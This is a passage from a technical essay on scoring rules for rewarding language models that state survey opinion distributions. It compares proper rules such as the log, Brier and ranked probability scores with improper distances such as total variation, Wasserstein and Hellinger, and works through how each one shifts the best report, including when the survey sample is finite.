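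The log score depends only on the probability that the report gave to the respondent's answer. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) note in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that it is essentially the only proper rule with this feature. This result requires at least three options, because with two, the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. A trainer who wants to reward only the probability of the observed answer with a proper rule therefore has little choice but to use its logarithm.

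### The Brier score and squared distance

The Brier score treats the observed answer as a histogram with 100% on that option, and its penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between that histogram and the report. If the report gives the observed answer probability rᵢ, the reward is 2rᵢ − 1 minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities.

Under a belief p, the expected reward for reporting r is twice the sum of the products of p and r, minus the sum of the squares of r, minus 1. Completing the square turns this into the sum of the squares of p, minus 1, minus the sum of the squared gaps between p and r over all the options. Only the last sum depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. The score divergence is therefore this last sum, which is the squared Euclidean distance between p and r.

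With two options, each gap counts twice, once for "agree" and once for "disagree". In the running example, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.0384 = 0.0768 for a report of 36% and 2 × 0.064 = 0.128 for a report of 20%. Some papers halve the penalty, but multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the best report.

Both rewards favour 36%:

| Reported agreement | Expected forward KL | Expected squared Euclidean distance |
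|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| 36% | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| 50% | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| 60% | 0.201 | 0.192 |

### The ranked probability score for ordered answers

Many survey questions have ordered answers, such as "very interested", "somewhat interested", "not very interested" and "not at all interested". The log and Brier scores don't depend on this order, so shuffling the options the same way in the report and the survey leaves the score unchanged.

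The ranked probability score uses the order of the options. It cuts the scale between each pair of neighbouring options, so a four-point scale has three cuts. Each cut turns the survey question into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the respondent is at least somewhat interested. The score applies the squared penalty to each of these questions and adds the results. The continuous ranked probability score does the same at every possible threshold.

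The score is strictly proper because the policy does best at every cut by answering honestly, and exactly one distribution over the four options gives its honest answers to all three questions. The score divergence is the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative shares (the shares of people at or above each cut).

In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, a group unanimously answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. Reporting "a fair amount" for everyone is wrong at one cut and has a penalty of 1, while reporting "not at all" for everyone is wrong at all three and has a penalty of 3. Wasserstein distance ranks the two reports the same way. On a scale with equal steps, it adds up the absolute differences between cumulative shares. The ranked probability score squares the differences before adding them, which makes it a Bregman divergence.

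With two options there is only one cut, so the penalty is half the Brier score's. The best report in the running example is therefore still 36%.

### Kernel scores and maximum mean discrepancy

Answers with no natural order can still be more or less similar to each other. In a question about voting, a developer may want to treat two left-wing parties as more alike than a left-wing party and a nationalist one. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of any two answers as a number. It must be positive definite, so that each answer can be represented as a point in some space and the kernel gives the inner product of any two points.

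A kernel score is the average similarity between the respondent's answer and an answer drawn from the report, minus half the average similarity between two independent draws from the report. Without the second term, the policy would do best by putting all its probability on the answer most similar, on average, to the ones it expected.

The divergence follows by averaging over the target and subtracting the result from the score of an honest report. What remains is half of the following sum:

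- the average similarity between two draws from the target;
- plus the average similarity between two draws from the report;
- minus twice the average similarity between a draw from the target and a draw from the report.

This sum is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If each answer is a point, the maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the average position under the report and the average position under the target. *Strictly Proper Kernel Scoring Rules and Divergences* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2017) credits a 2015 paper by Zawadzki and Lahaie with connecting the discrepancy to kernel scores.

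Every kernel score is proper, but not all are strictly proper. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* that a kernel score is strictly proper exactly when no two distributions have the same average position.

A careless choice of kernel can violate this condition. Suppose a developer codes a five-point scale as the numbers 1 to 5 and uses the product of two codes as their similarity. Each distribution is then represented only by its average code. A group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as a group in which everyone answers 3. A policy that believes the group is polarised would therefore expect the same reward for reporting that everyone is neutral as for reporting its true belief.

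The Brier score comes from the simplest kernel, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. A kernel that falls by the same amount with each step between answers on an ordered scale gives the ranked probability score, up to a constant factor. The log score is not a kernel score, because its divergence isn't symmetric. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with symmetric divergences. They also note that a trainer can estimate a kernel score from samples of the forecast, which helps when a model's report consists of repeated answers.

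### How proper rewards differ

All strictly proper rewards have the same best report, but they differ in how much they penalize other reports. The table gives the penalties for five wrong reports, the first three on questions with two options and the last two on a four-point scale.

| Survey result | Report | Forward KL | Squared Euclidean distance | Ranked probability score's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
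| 50% agree | 50.9% agree | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.00008 |
| 1% agree | 0.1% agree | 0.014 | 0.00016 | 0.00008 |
| 1% agree | 0% agree | infinite | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| all "a great deal" | all "a fair amount" | infinite | 2 | 1 |
| all "a great deal" | all "not at all" | infinite | 2 | 3 |

The first two reports are each wrong by 0.9 percentage points. Squared distance penalises them equally, but forward KL penalises the error about the rare answer 87 times as heavily. According to Neyman and Roughgarden, whoever sets the reward chooses between the two rules by making a value judgment about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same probability or very different.

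Mark Schervish showed, in a result Gneiting and Raftery discuss, that proper rules for two options are, with minor exceptions, weighted mixtures of threshold rules. Suppose a decision depends on whether the probability of "agree" is above some threshold q. The threshold rule penalizes a report below q by 1 − q if the respondent agrees, and a report above q by q if the respondent disagrees. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score weights each one by 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

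The log score puts a lot of weight on the extremes, which favours it if the model's users need to know, for example, whether 1% or 0.1% of a group supports political violence. With squared distance, reporting 0% instead of 1% lowers the reward by only 0.0002. Honesty is still optimal, but the difference may get lost in training noise. If users mostly care which side has a majority, there is little reason to put so much weight on the extremes.

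The difference affects which of two imperfect models scores better. Suppose 49% of a group agree, 50% disagree and 1% choose "neither". Model A reports 42%, 57% and 1%. Model B reports 49.9%, 50% and 0.1%. Model A has the lower forward KL (0.0100 against 0.0141), even though it is seven points off on both common answers. Model B has a much lower squared distance (0.00016 against 0.0098). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data doesn't remove this kind of disagreement between proper rules. Since no trained model is perfect, a developer has to choose the rule with the likely errors in mind.

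The log score's infinite penalties are a practical problem for models that state percentages. A model that believes 0.3% of a group would choose an answer may well round this to 0%, and the penalty is then infinite if even one respondent chose it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper on improving forecasts, leaves the log score out of its main results because the score's penalties have no upper limit. The Brier score, the ranked probability score and kernel scores all have bounded penalties when the list of answers is finite.

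### Adjustments that break propriety

The log score becomes improper if it is repaired with a floor, so that the reward treats any probability below 1% as 1%. Suppose the policy believes that 2% of a group agree. An honest report has an expected reward of −0.098. A report of 0% earns ln 0.01 if the respondent agrees and ln 1 = 0 if the respondent disagrees, for an expected reward of −0.092. The policy therefore does better by reporting that nobody agrees, which is the error the log score was meant to punish. The same is true for any belief up to about 2.7%.

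Rescaling the penalty can do more damage. Questions differ in difficulty, so a trainer may want to divide each question's penalty by the penalty for a naive report, such as equal shares for all options. Forecasters use a similar comparison with a baseline, called a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the underlying rule is proper.

In the running example, a report of equal shares would be off by 30 points if the group's share is 20% and by 10 points if it is 60%. Dividing the squared gap by the square of these misses makes an error in the second case count nine times as much as the same error in the first. This moves the best report from 36% to about 54%, so the policy would report majority agreement even though it believes a majority probably disagrees. The best report changes because the divisor depends on the survey result, which the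 policy doesn't know when it reports. Dividing by a number fixed in advance for each question would leave the best report unchanged.

A sum of strictly proper rules is also strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. A trainer who wants to give credit for near misses on an ordered scale and some extra protection for rare answers can therefore add a small multiple of the log score to the ranked probability score, and the mean belief remains the best report. But the sum keeps the log score's infinite penalties, so the model must give every answer some probability.

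## What the common distances reward instead

Most distances that researchers use to compare a model's answers with a survey are not Bregman divergences. A policy rewarded for keeping one of these distances small can therefore often do better by reporting something other than its mean belief. The best report and the size of the improvement depend on the distance.

### A test for symmetric distances

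A distance is symmetric if swapping the report and the target leaves it unchanged. Gneiting and Raftery describe Leonard Savage's 1971 finding that, on a question with two options, a symmetric score divergence must be a constant times the squared difference between the reported and target shares.

The reason lies in the tangents. The score divergence from p to r is the vertical gap at p between the curve G and its tangent at r. If the divergence is symmetric, the gap at r under the tangent at p has the same size, which gives

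2(G(p) − G(r)) = (G′(p) + G′(r))(p − r).

This means the curve's average slope between any two points equals the average of its slopes at those points. Parabolas are the only strictly convex curves with this property, and for a parabola the gap is proportional to the square of the horizontal distance.

So a symmetric distance must quadruple when the difference between the shares doubles, and must stay the same when both shares shift by the same amount.

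Total variation, Wasserstein distance, Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and unsquared Euclidean distance all fail the first check. Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between two sets of cumulative shares. With two options, the first three distances equal the gap between the shares, and Euclidean distance is that gap times √2. Under all four, a miss of 20 points therefore counts twice as much as a miss of 10.

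Squared Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence fail the second check. Squared Hellinger distance is 0.0513 between 0% and 10% agreement but 0.0050 between 45% and 55%, about a tenth as much. The Jensen–Shannon divergences for the same pairs are 0.0360 and 0.0050.

Savage's condition doesn't cover reverse KL, which isn't symmetric.

### Forward KL among the f-divergences

Total variation, squared Hellinger distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and both directions of KL are all f-divergences. If tᵢ is the target's share for option i and rᵢ is the report's, an f-divergence is Σᵢ rᵢ f(tᵢ/rᵢ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(x) = x ln x gives forward KL, f(x) = −ln x gives reverse KL, and f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives total variation.

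Forward KL and its multiples are the only f-divergences that are also Bregman divergences. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved this for two or more options in *Information Measures*. Waghmare and Ziegel state that no other f-divergence therefore corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

The theorem assumes a convex function that is differentiable wherever every option has a positive probability. It takes the target distribution first and the report second, so reverse KL is not an exception. It covers the divergence itself but not functions of it. Jiao and colleagues point out that, with two options, squaring a multiple of total variation gives a multiple of the squared gap, which is a Bregman divergence.

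Squaring total variation fixes the problem for two-option questions, but not for questions with more options. Suppose a policy assigns equal probability to shares of 60%, 20% and 20% and shares of 20%, 40% and 40% on a three-option question. Its mean belief is 40%, 30% and 30%. Reporting 40%, 40% and 20% earns the same reward as reporting that mean, because both reports are 20 points of total variation from each possibility.

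The result is inconvenient because f-divergences never increase when someone merges answer options, whereas squared distance can. Suppose 20% of a group strongly agree, 20% agree and 60% disagree, and the model reports 10%, 10% and 80%. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.06. Merging the two kinds of agreement raises it to 0.08, although the report is no better or worse. Forward KL is 0.105 either way. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, forward KL is the only Bregman divergence that never changes under merges like this one, which lose no information about which distribution an answer came from. Harremoës has the same result. Because merging options can change squared distance, a developer who uses the Brier score should fix the answer options before comparing scores.

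### Distances that reward a median

In the running example, the share who agree is 20% with probability 0.6 and 60% with probability 0.4.

Total variation is ½ Σ |tᵢ − rᵢ|. With two options, the expected penalty is lowest at the median share, which is 20%. With more options, the medians may not add up to 100%. The best report then sets every share at the same quantile of the policy's belief about that share, chosen so that the shares total 100%.

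Suppose a policy believes a group is unanimous but gives each of three answers a one-third chance of being the unanimous one. If the group chose option i, the total variation is 1 − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the share the policy reported for that option. The expected penalty is therefore two-thirds for every possible report, so the reward doesn't favor the policy's mean belief over any other distribution. If the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, the report with the lowest expected penalty gives 100% to the most likely answer.

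Total variation can also mislead when a model's probabilities for the valid answers don't add up to 1. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) computes it from raw token probabilities without rescaling them. The untrained model gave almost no probability to any valid answer, which capped its total variation at 0.5. A model that put all its probability on an answer nobody chose would score 1. Used as a reward, this formula would make not answering safer than answering, so a trainer has to rescale the probabilities or penalise invalid answers separately.

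On a scale with equal steps, Wasserstein distance is Σ |Tₖ − Rₖ|, where Tₖ and Rₖ are the target's and the report's cumulative shares at cut k. The best report therefore sets each Rₖ to the median of Tₖ. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) derives this for distributions on a line. Unlike medians of separate shares, medians of cumulative shares always form a valid distribution, because they can't decrease from one cut to the next.

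The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest of the same differences, max |Tₖ − Rₖ|. With two options, the best report is again the median. With more than two, the best report minimises the expected value of this largest difference, and no simple formula gives it.

Euclidean distance is the square root of Σ (tᵢ − rᵢ)². The report that minimizes the expected distance is the spatial median. If each possible target pulled on the report with a force equal to its probability, regardless of distance, the pulls would balance at the spatial median. With two options, it is the ordinary median.

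All four distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. This property is enough to determine the best report in the running example. Suppose a policy assigns more than half of its probability to one group distribution. Moving the report away from that distribution by some distance raises the penalty by that distance with a probability above one-half. In the remaining cases, by the triangle inequality, the penalty falls by at most the same distance. The move therefore always increases the expected penalty.

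So under any penalty that is a distance in this strict sense, a policy that thinks one possibility is more likely than not does best to report it as if it were certain. Hellinger distance and the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence also obey the triangle inequality, so the best report under either in the running example is 20%.

### Distances that reward other averages

Reverse KL, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergence need a different method. *Minimization Problems on Strictly Convex Divergences* (Nishiyama, 2020) gives a general condition for the report with the lowest expected divergence. At that report, adding a little probability to an option changes the expected divergence at the same rate for every option, so shifting a little probability from one option to another doesn't lower it. If the divergence is smooth and strictly convex in the report, a report that meets this condition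 is the unique minimum.

Reverse KL is Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/tᵢ). Applying the condition gives a normalised geometric mean. For each option, the policy raises each possible share to the power of its probability and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one across the options. In the running example, the products are 0.2^0.6 × 0.6^0.4 = 0.310 for "agree" and 0.8^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 = 0.606 for "disagree". After rescaling, the best report is 33.9% agreement.

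A geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero. Suppose a policy assigns a 90% chance to 60% of a group agreeing and a 10% chance to nobody agreeing. Its mean belief is 54%, but its best report under reverse KL is 0%, because any higher report has a 10% chance of an infinite penalty. This problem is likely with sparse histograms, which often contain options that nobody chose. Ma and colleagues avoid a related problem by not splitting respondents by every demographic trait at once, since the resulting groups would be too small to estimate reliably.

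Reverse KL is easy to use by accident. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, correctly say that the score divergence of the log score is a KL divergence, but their formula averages over the forecast, which makes it reverse KL. Waghmare and Ziegel give the right order, averaging over the observations. *No Preference Left Behind* also writes its training loss with the model's distribution first, and taken literally, that loss favours the geometric mean.

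Squared Hellinger distance is ½ Σ (√tᵢ − √rᵢ)², which equals 1 − Σ √(tᵢrᵢ). The only feature of the targets that affects the expected penalty is the average of √tᵢ for each option. The best report is those averages squared, then rescaled to sum to 1. In the running example, the averages are 0.578 and 0.790, their squares are 0.334 and 0.624, and the best report is 34.9%.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½ KL(t‖m) + ½ KL(r‖m), where m is the midpoint between the target t and the report r. The best report under this distance has no closed formula, because each midpoint depends on the report. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds it by repeated approximation. With two options, the log-odds of the best report must equal the average log-odds of the midpoints, and a report of 34.9% meets this condition.

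The last column of the table shows how much higher the expected penalty is for an honest report of 36% than for the best one.

| Penalty | Best report in general | Best report in the example | Extra penalty for reporting 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, forward KL | mean | 36% | none |
| Squared Hellinger | squared average of square roots, rescaled | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | no closed formula | 34.9% | 0.3% |
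| Reverse KL | geometric mean, rescaled | 33.9% | 1.2% |
| Total variation | shares at a common quantile | 20% | 20% |
| Wasserstein | medians of cumulative shares | 20% | 20% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | lowest expected worst miss | 20% | 20% |
| Euclidean, not squared | spatial median | 20% | 20% |
| Hellinger, not squared | no simple formula | 20% | 22% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | no simple formula | 20% | 23% |

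### How much an improper reward matters

Every reward in the table except the first is improper, but they differ greatly in how strongly they encourage misreporting. Rewarding low Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the policy a reason to move its report about one point away from its true belief, and the gain from doing so is so small that training noise may hide it. Rewarding low total variation gives the policy a strong reason to ignore the 40% chance that most of the group agrees.

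The milder distances distort reports more when an opinion may be rare. Suppose a policy thinks it equally likely that 0.1% or 20% of a group would answer "yes". Its mean belief is about 10%, but the report with the highest expected reward is only 7.1% under Jensen–Shannon divergence, 6.0% under squared Hellinger distance and 1.6% under reverse KL.

Developers do train on such rewards. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) had models of up to 3 billion parameters state a distribution over the answers to survey questions, and rewarded them for how close it was to each group's predicted distribution. They mainly measured closeness by Jensen–Shannon divergence for questions from GlobalOpinionQA, whose options they treat as unordered, and by Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA, whose options they treat as ordered. By the calculations above, Jensen–Shannon divergence changes the best report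 slightly on most questions, and Wasserstein distance can change it a lot.

In Srewa and colleagues' setup, one report has to serve many groups, so the same problem arises even without uncertainty. Suppose 20% agree in six of ten groups and 60% agree in the other four. If the trainer averages the Wasserstein rewards of the ten groups, the best single report is 20%, whatever the other four groups think. With squared distance, it would be 36%. Srewa and colleagues observe that averaging rewards underserves the worst-off groups, and propose giving more weight to groups that have been doing badly. Part of the problem may come from the choice of distance, and changing the distance would be a simpler fix for that part.

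### A question with four ordered answers

With only two options, Wasserstein distance and total variation are the same. A longer scale shows how they differ. Suppose a policy considers three answer distributions equally likely for the question about interest in politics:

| | Very interested | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Possibility B | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
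| Possibility C | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| **Mean belief** | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

At the cut after "very interested", the cumulative shares are 60%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 20%. At the next cut, they are 80%, 40% and 30%, with a median of 40%. At the last cut, they are 90%, 80% and 40%, with a median of 80%. The best report under Wasserstein distance is therefore 20%, 20%, 40% and 20%.

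The mean belief puts most people at the two ends of the scale, whereas the Wasserstein report has a single peak at "not very interested". The report also doesn't match any of the three possibilities, because each median can come from a different one. The Wasserstein report has an expected penalty of 0.50 steps on the scale, compared with 0.60 for the mean belief.

| Penalty | Very interested | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all |
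|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, forward KL, ranked probability score | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Wasserstein | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Euclidean, not squared | 27% | 21% | 22% | 30% |
| Squared Hellinger | 29.4% | 21.4% | 19.9% | 29.4% |
| Reverse KL | 28.7% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 28.7% |

(Rounding makes the last two rows add up to slightly more than 100%.)

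Total variation isn't in the table because it has no single best report here. The lowest possible expected total variation is 30 points, and the mean belief, the Wasserstein report and a report of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20% all achieve it. The policy could therefore report that half the group is very interested in politics without lowering its expected reward.

Euclidean distance moved the report by 16 points in the two-option example and by at most three here. No possibility here has more than half of the probability, so the triangle inequality no longer forces the report to equal one of them. The harm an improper distance does therefore depends on the policy's beliefs, which the developer usually doesn't know.

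### Square roots, thresholds and skill scores

A developer can also start with a proper reward and make it improper by changing it. The reward stays proper if the developer adds a term that doesn't depend on the report or multiplies the reward by a positive constant, but not under most other changes.

The most common example is taking a square root. The best report is 36% when the penalty is the squared gap and 20% when it is the square root of that. A square root shrinks large penalties more than small ones, so it favours reports that are exactly right some of the time over reports that are moderately wrong all of the time. Squaring the squared gap instead makes large misses dominate the penalty, which raises the best report to 38.7%.

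The distinction is easy to miss when a measure's name or abbreviation doesn't show whether it includes the square root. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares the opinions implicit in reward models with those of people, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and notes that the divergence is more common. The choice mostly affects the scale when the measure is used for grading, but when it is used as a reward, the choice changes the best report in the running example from 34.9% to 20%.

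Threshold rewards are worse, as when a trainer gives a fixed reward for any answer within five points of the survey. Reports between 15% and 25% then earn the reward with probability 0.6, and an honest report of 36% never earns it. If the tolerance is 20 points instead, the best report is exactly 40%, which always earns the reward, even though the model's belief hasn't changed.

Skill scores, which divide by the penalty of a naive report, distort total variation as well as squared distance. Hu and colleagues use a score of this kind. Their basic formula is 100 × (1 − the report's total variation ÷ the total variation of equal shares). In the running example, where equal shares miss by 30 or 10 points, the policy expects these scores:

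| Reported agreement | Score if 20% agree | Score if 60% agree | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | −300 | −60 |
| 36% | 47 | −140 | −28 |
| 60% | −33 | 100 | 20 |

Total variation favours 20%, and this normalised version favours 60%. Neither favours the mean.

Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset, because the basic formula is undefined when people's answers are spread evenly. This also removes nearly all of the distortion caused by the division, since one question hardly affects the average of a large dataset. Total variation itself still rewards a report of 20% most. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar result by Allan Murphy, that the benefit of misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

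Dividing by a fixed number is still harmless. For example, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) divides Wasserstein distance by the number of options minus one, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cosine similarity, another reward that Srewa and colleagues use, has a divisor of the harmful kind. It multiplies the report's share by the target's share for each option, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two distributions' lengths, where a distribution's length is the square root of its sum of squared shares. Dividing only by the report's length would give the spherical score averaged over respondents, which is strictly proper. But the target's length depends on the survey result, and dividing by it too moves the best report in the running example to 37.3%. A trainer can fix this by leaving out the target's length.

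Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that almost any scoring rule can be made proper. The trainer asks for the policy's belief, finds the report with the best expected score under the original rule given that belief, and scores that report instead. Because the trainer already picks the best report for the stated belief, the policy cannot improve its expected score by lying about what it believes. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives a short proof.

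The repair doesn't always produce a useful reward. If the trainer penalises total variation from one respondent's answer, the best report gives 100% to the option the policy finds most likely. The repaired reward therefore depends only on whether the respondent chose the option with the highest reported share. This rule is proper, but a policy that believes 36% would earn the same reward by reporting 1%.

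### The case for these distances

One reason researchers use improper distances is that people can understand the numbers. As Arabi and colleagues note, total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A total variation of 0.14 therefore means that the report is at most 14 percentage points off for any combination of answers, while a KL divergence of 0.084 has no such interpretation.

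Wasserstein distance also takes the order of the answers into account. For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it instead of KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence for answers on a scale from 1 to 10. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests models as stand-ins for people in business experiments, uses it for decisions such as prices and order quantities.

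This is a good argument against KL for ordered answers, but not against the ranked probability score. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues start from a list of properties that engineers wanted in such a measure. It should equal the ordinary difference when each distribution is concentrated on a single value, respond to every feature of the distributions, and have the same units as the quantity. Wasserstein distance meets all these requirements. The ranked probability score's divergence also meets them on a scale with equal steps and, unlike Wasserstein distance, is proper.

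Symmetry is a weaker argument, because the survey and the report have different roles in a reward, and propriety requires the survey to come first in KL. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that reversing the two distributions in KL could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people's opinions. That is a fair worry when nothing determines their order. A developer who still wants symmetry can use squared distance.

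The best defence of using a common distance is that it serves only for evaluation, so it can't train a model to misreport. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues themselves say that concerns about improper divergences depend on the task. The choice of distance also may not matter much when the differences between models are large. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) proposes a method for predicting the opinions of groups. That method ranks first or second in every comparison under both Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance, and the order of the other methods is mostly stable too.

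Rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, training improved all seven models on average by both measures, but which trained model is best depends on the measure. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is best by Jensen–Shannon divergence, with an average similarity of 0.826 against 0.823 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but the Llama model is best by Wasserstein distance, with an average of 0.067 against 0.075.

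An improper measure can also rank an honest model below one that misreports. Suppose the evidence on many questions supports the same belief as in the running example, and 20% of the group does agree on six-tenths of those questions and 60% on the rest. A model that always reports 20% then has a lower average total variation than the honest model, which always reports 36%. The score correctly describes how close past reports were to the surveys, but it is a poor guide to which model gives the better probability that a random member agrees.

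The defence fails once a developer uses the score to make choices. Picking the checkpoint, prompt or sampling temperature with the lowest total variation selects for reports near the median, even if every training step used forward KL. The effect is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the developer compares only a few candidates. A developer can avoid it by making these choices with a proper score and quoting total variation alongside as a number readers can interpret.

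## Scoring against a limited number of respondents

The tables above give the best reports when the survey reveals a group's exact shares. In practice, the target is a histogram of k people's answers. If 36% of a group agrees and the survey reaches ten members, the histogram can show 30% or 40% but never 36%. An improper distance can therefore reward a policy for misreporting even when its belief about the group's shares is exactly right.

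To isolate this effect, suppose at first that the policy is certain that 36% of the group agrees, and that the respondents are a random sample of the group.

### k-propriety

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues met this problem in climate science, where researchers compare a model's simulated temperatures with a limited number of observations. They call a divergence k-proper if its expected value against a sample of k observations is lowest when the report is the distribution the observations came from. Write D(t, r) for the divergence from the sample's histogram t to the report r, and g for the true distribution. Then D is k-proper if, for every g and every r,

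E[D(t, g)] ≤ E[D(t, r)].

They prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every k. Let S(r, y) be the penalty that a proper scoring rule gives to report r when a respondent answers y. The rule's divergence from the histogram to the report is the average of S(r, y) over the k respondents, minus a term that depends only on their answers. Each answer is drawn from g, so the average penalty has the same expected value as the penalty against a single respondent. The expected divergence is therefore that value minus a constant that doesn't depend on the report. Because the rule is proper, reporting g minimizes the expected divergence.

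The proof also shows that misreporting adds D(g, r) to the expected penalty for any k. With the squared gap, for example, the expected penalty in squared percentage points is 2,304/k + (36 − r)². Reporting 20% instead of 36% adds 256, whether the survey has one respondent or a million. A smaller sample makes the reward noisier but doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that the proof holds if all respondents have the same distribution, even if they are not independent, so a survey may interview people from the same household who tend to agree with each other.

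For KL divergence, the proof applies to the forward direction, not to the reversed formula in the preprint by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues. Reverse KL would be useless here because its expected value is infinite for every report, including the true one. Any finite sample might be unanimous, and reverse KL is then infinite unless the report is unanimous for the same answer.

### One respondent

The effect is largest when the survey reaches one person. The target is then 100% agreement with probability 0.36 and 0% with probability 0.64.

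| Penalty | Best report | Extra penalty for reporting 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (log score), squared distance (Brier score) | 36% | none |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 27.3% | 1.4% |
| Squared Hellinger | 24.0% | 2.4% |
| Total variation, Wasserstein | 0% | 28% |
| Hellinger, not squared | 0% | 43% |

When the policy was choosing between 20% and 60% agreement, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance moved the best report by only about one point. Here they move it by 9 and 12 points, respectively, because a single answer always puts the target at 0% or 100%.

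A developer can have this problem even with thousands of respondents. If the trainer computes the total variation between the report and each person's answer and then averages the results, every comparison uses a sample of one, and the best report is 0% however many people answered. To avoid this, the trainer has to combine the answers into a histogram before measuring the distance.

With a proper rule, the order of these steps doesn't affect the incentive, though it may affect how well training works. Suh and colleagues compared training on the full histogram with training on individual answers, each repeated in proportion to how often people gave it. Both use the log score, so they favour the same report, apart from rounding. Training on the histogram still gave better results, by more than rounding could explain.

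### How quickly the effect shrinks

With two options, the best report under total variation is the median of the policy's distribution over the share of the sample that agrees. The table shows the best reports for a policy that is certain that 36% of the group agrees. With ten respondents, the best report is 40%, because there is a 51% chance that at least four of them agree. Under any strictly proper rule, every entry would be 36%.

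| Respondents | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 36% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The incentive weakens faster than the best report moves. With ten respondents, the expected total variation is 12.4 points for an honest report and 12.3 points for a report of 40%.

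Under total variation, the best-scoring report in the last two rows is exactly 36%, partly because 36% of 100 and of 1,000 are whole numbers. The median number of people who agree is always less than one person away from the average, so the distortion is less than one percentage point with 100 respondents and less than a tenth of a point with 1,000.

A distortion of one point still matters if the opinion is rare. If a sample is more likely than not to include nobody who holds a view, total variation favours reporting that nobody in the group holds it. This applies to views held by less than 6.7% of the group with ten respondents, and less than 0.7% with 100.

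Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give examples for other distances. For Wasserstein distance, they use a quantity that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and observe it once. The honest report, which spreads its probability evenly, has an expected distance of 1/3 from the observation. A report that puts all its probability on 1/2 has an expected distance of 1/4, so false certainty does better. (The continuous ranked probability score reverses this, with a penalty of 1/6 for the honest report and 1/4 for the false one.)

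For larger samples, they replaced the single value with k evenly spaced ones. In simulations, this report also beat the honest one for samples of up to 25. Wasserstein distance may still be unsafe for samples larger than 25, because they tested only one kind of false report and another kind might beat the honest one there.

Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can reward the opposite mistake. With one observation of the same quantity, a report that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1 has an expected distance of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the honest report. Similar reports also did better than the honest report for samples of up to five observations.

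Their example for Hellinger distance has two options, like a survey question. The true share choosing one option is 25%, and the false report is 10%. With one respondent, the expected distance is 0.377 for the false report and 0.451 for the true one, so the false report scores better (lower is better). In their simulations, the false report also scored better with samples of 2, 5, 6 and 10. The true report scored better with samples of 3 and 4, where one person makes up 33% or 25% of the sample, so the sample share is often close or equal to the reported 25%. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a few respondents always improves the incentive to report honestly.

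### Asymptotic propriety

All three distances are asymptotically proper, which means that the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty in the limit as k grows. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that a distance has this property if it meets two conditions. For each true distribution, the distance to a sample must have an upper bound that holds for every sample size, and the distance must almost surely shrink to zero as the sample grows. The expected penalty for an honest report then also shrinks to zero, and no report can have a penalty below zero.

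This guarantee is weak because we can't tell from it how many respondents are enough, which depends on the distance, the true shares and the false reports available. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore recommend score divergences, which don't require anyone to judge whether k is large enough.

### How many people are in a subgroup

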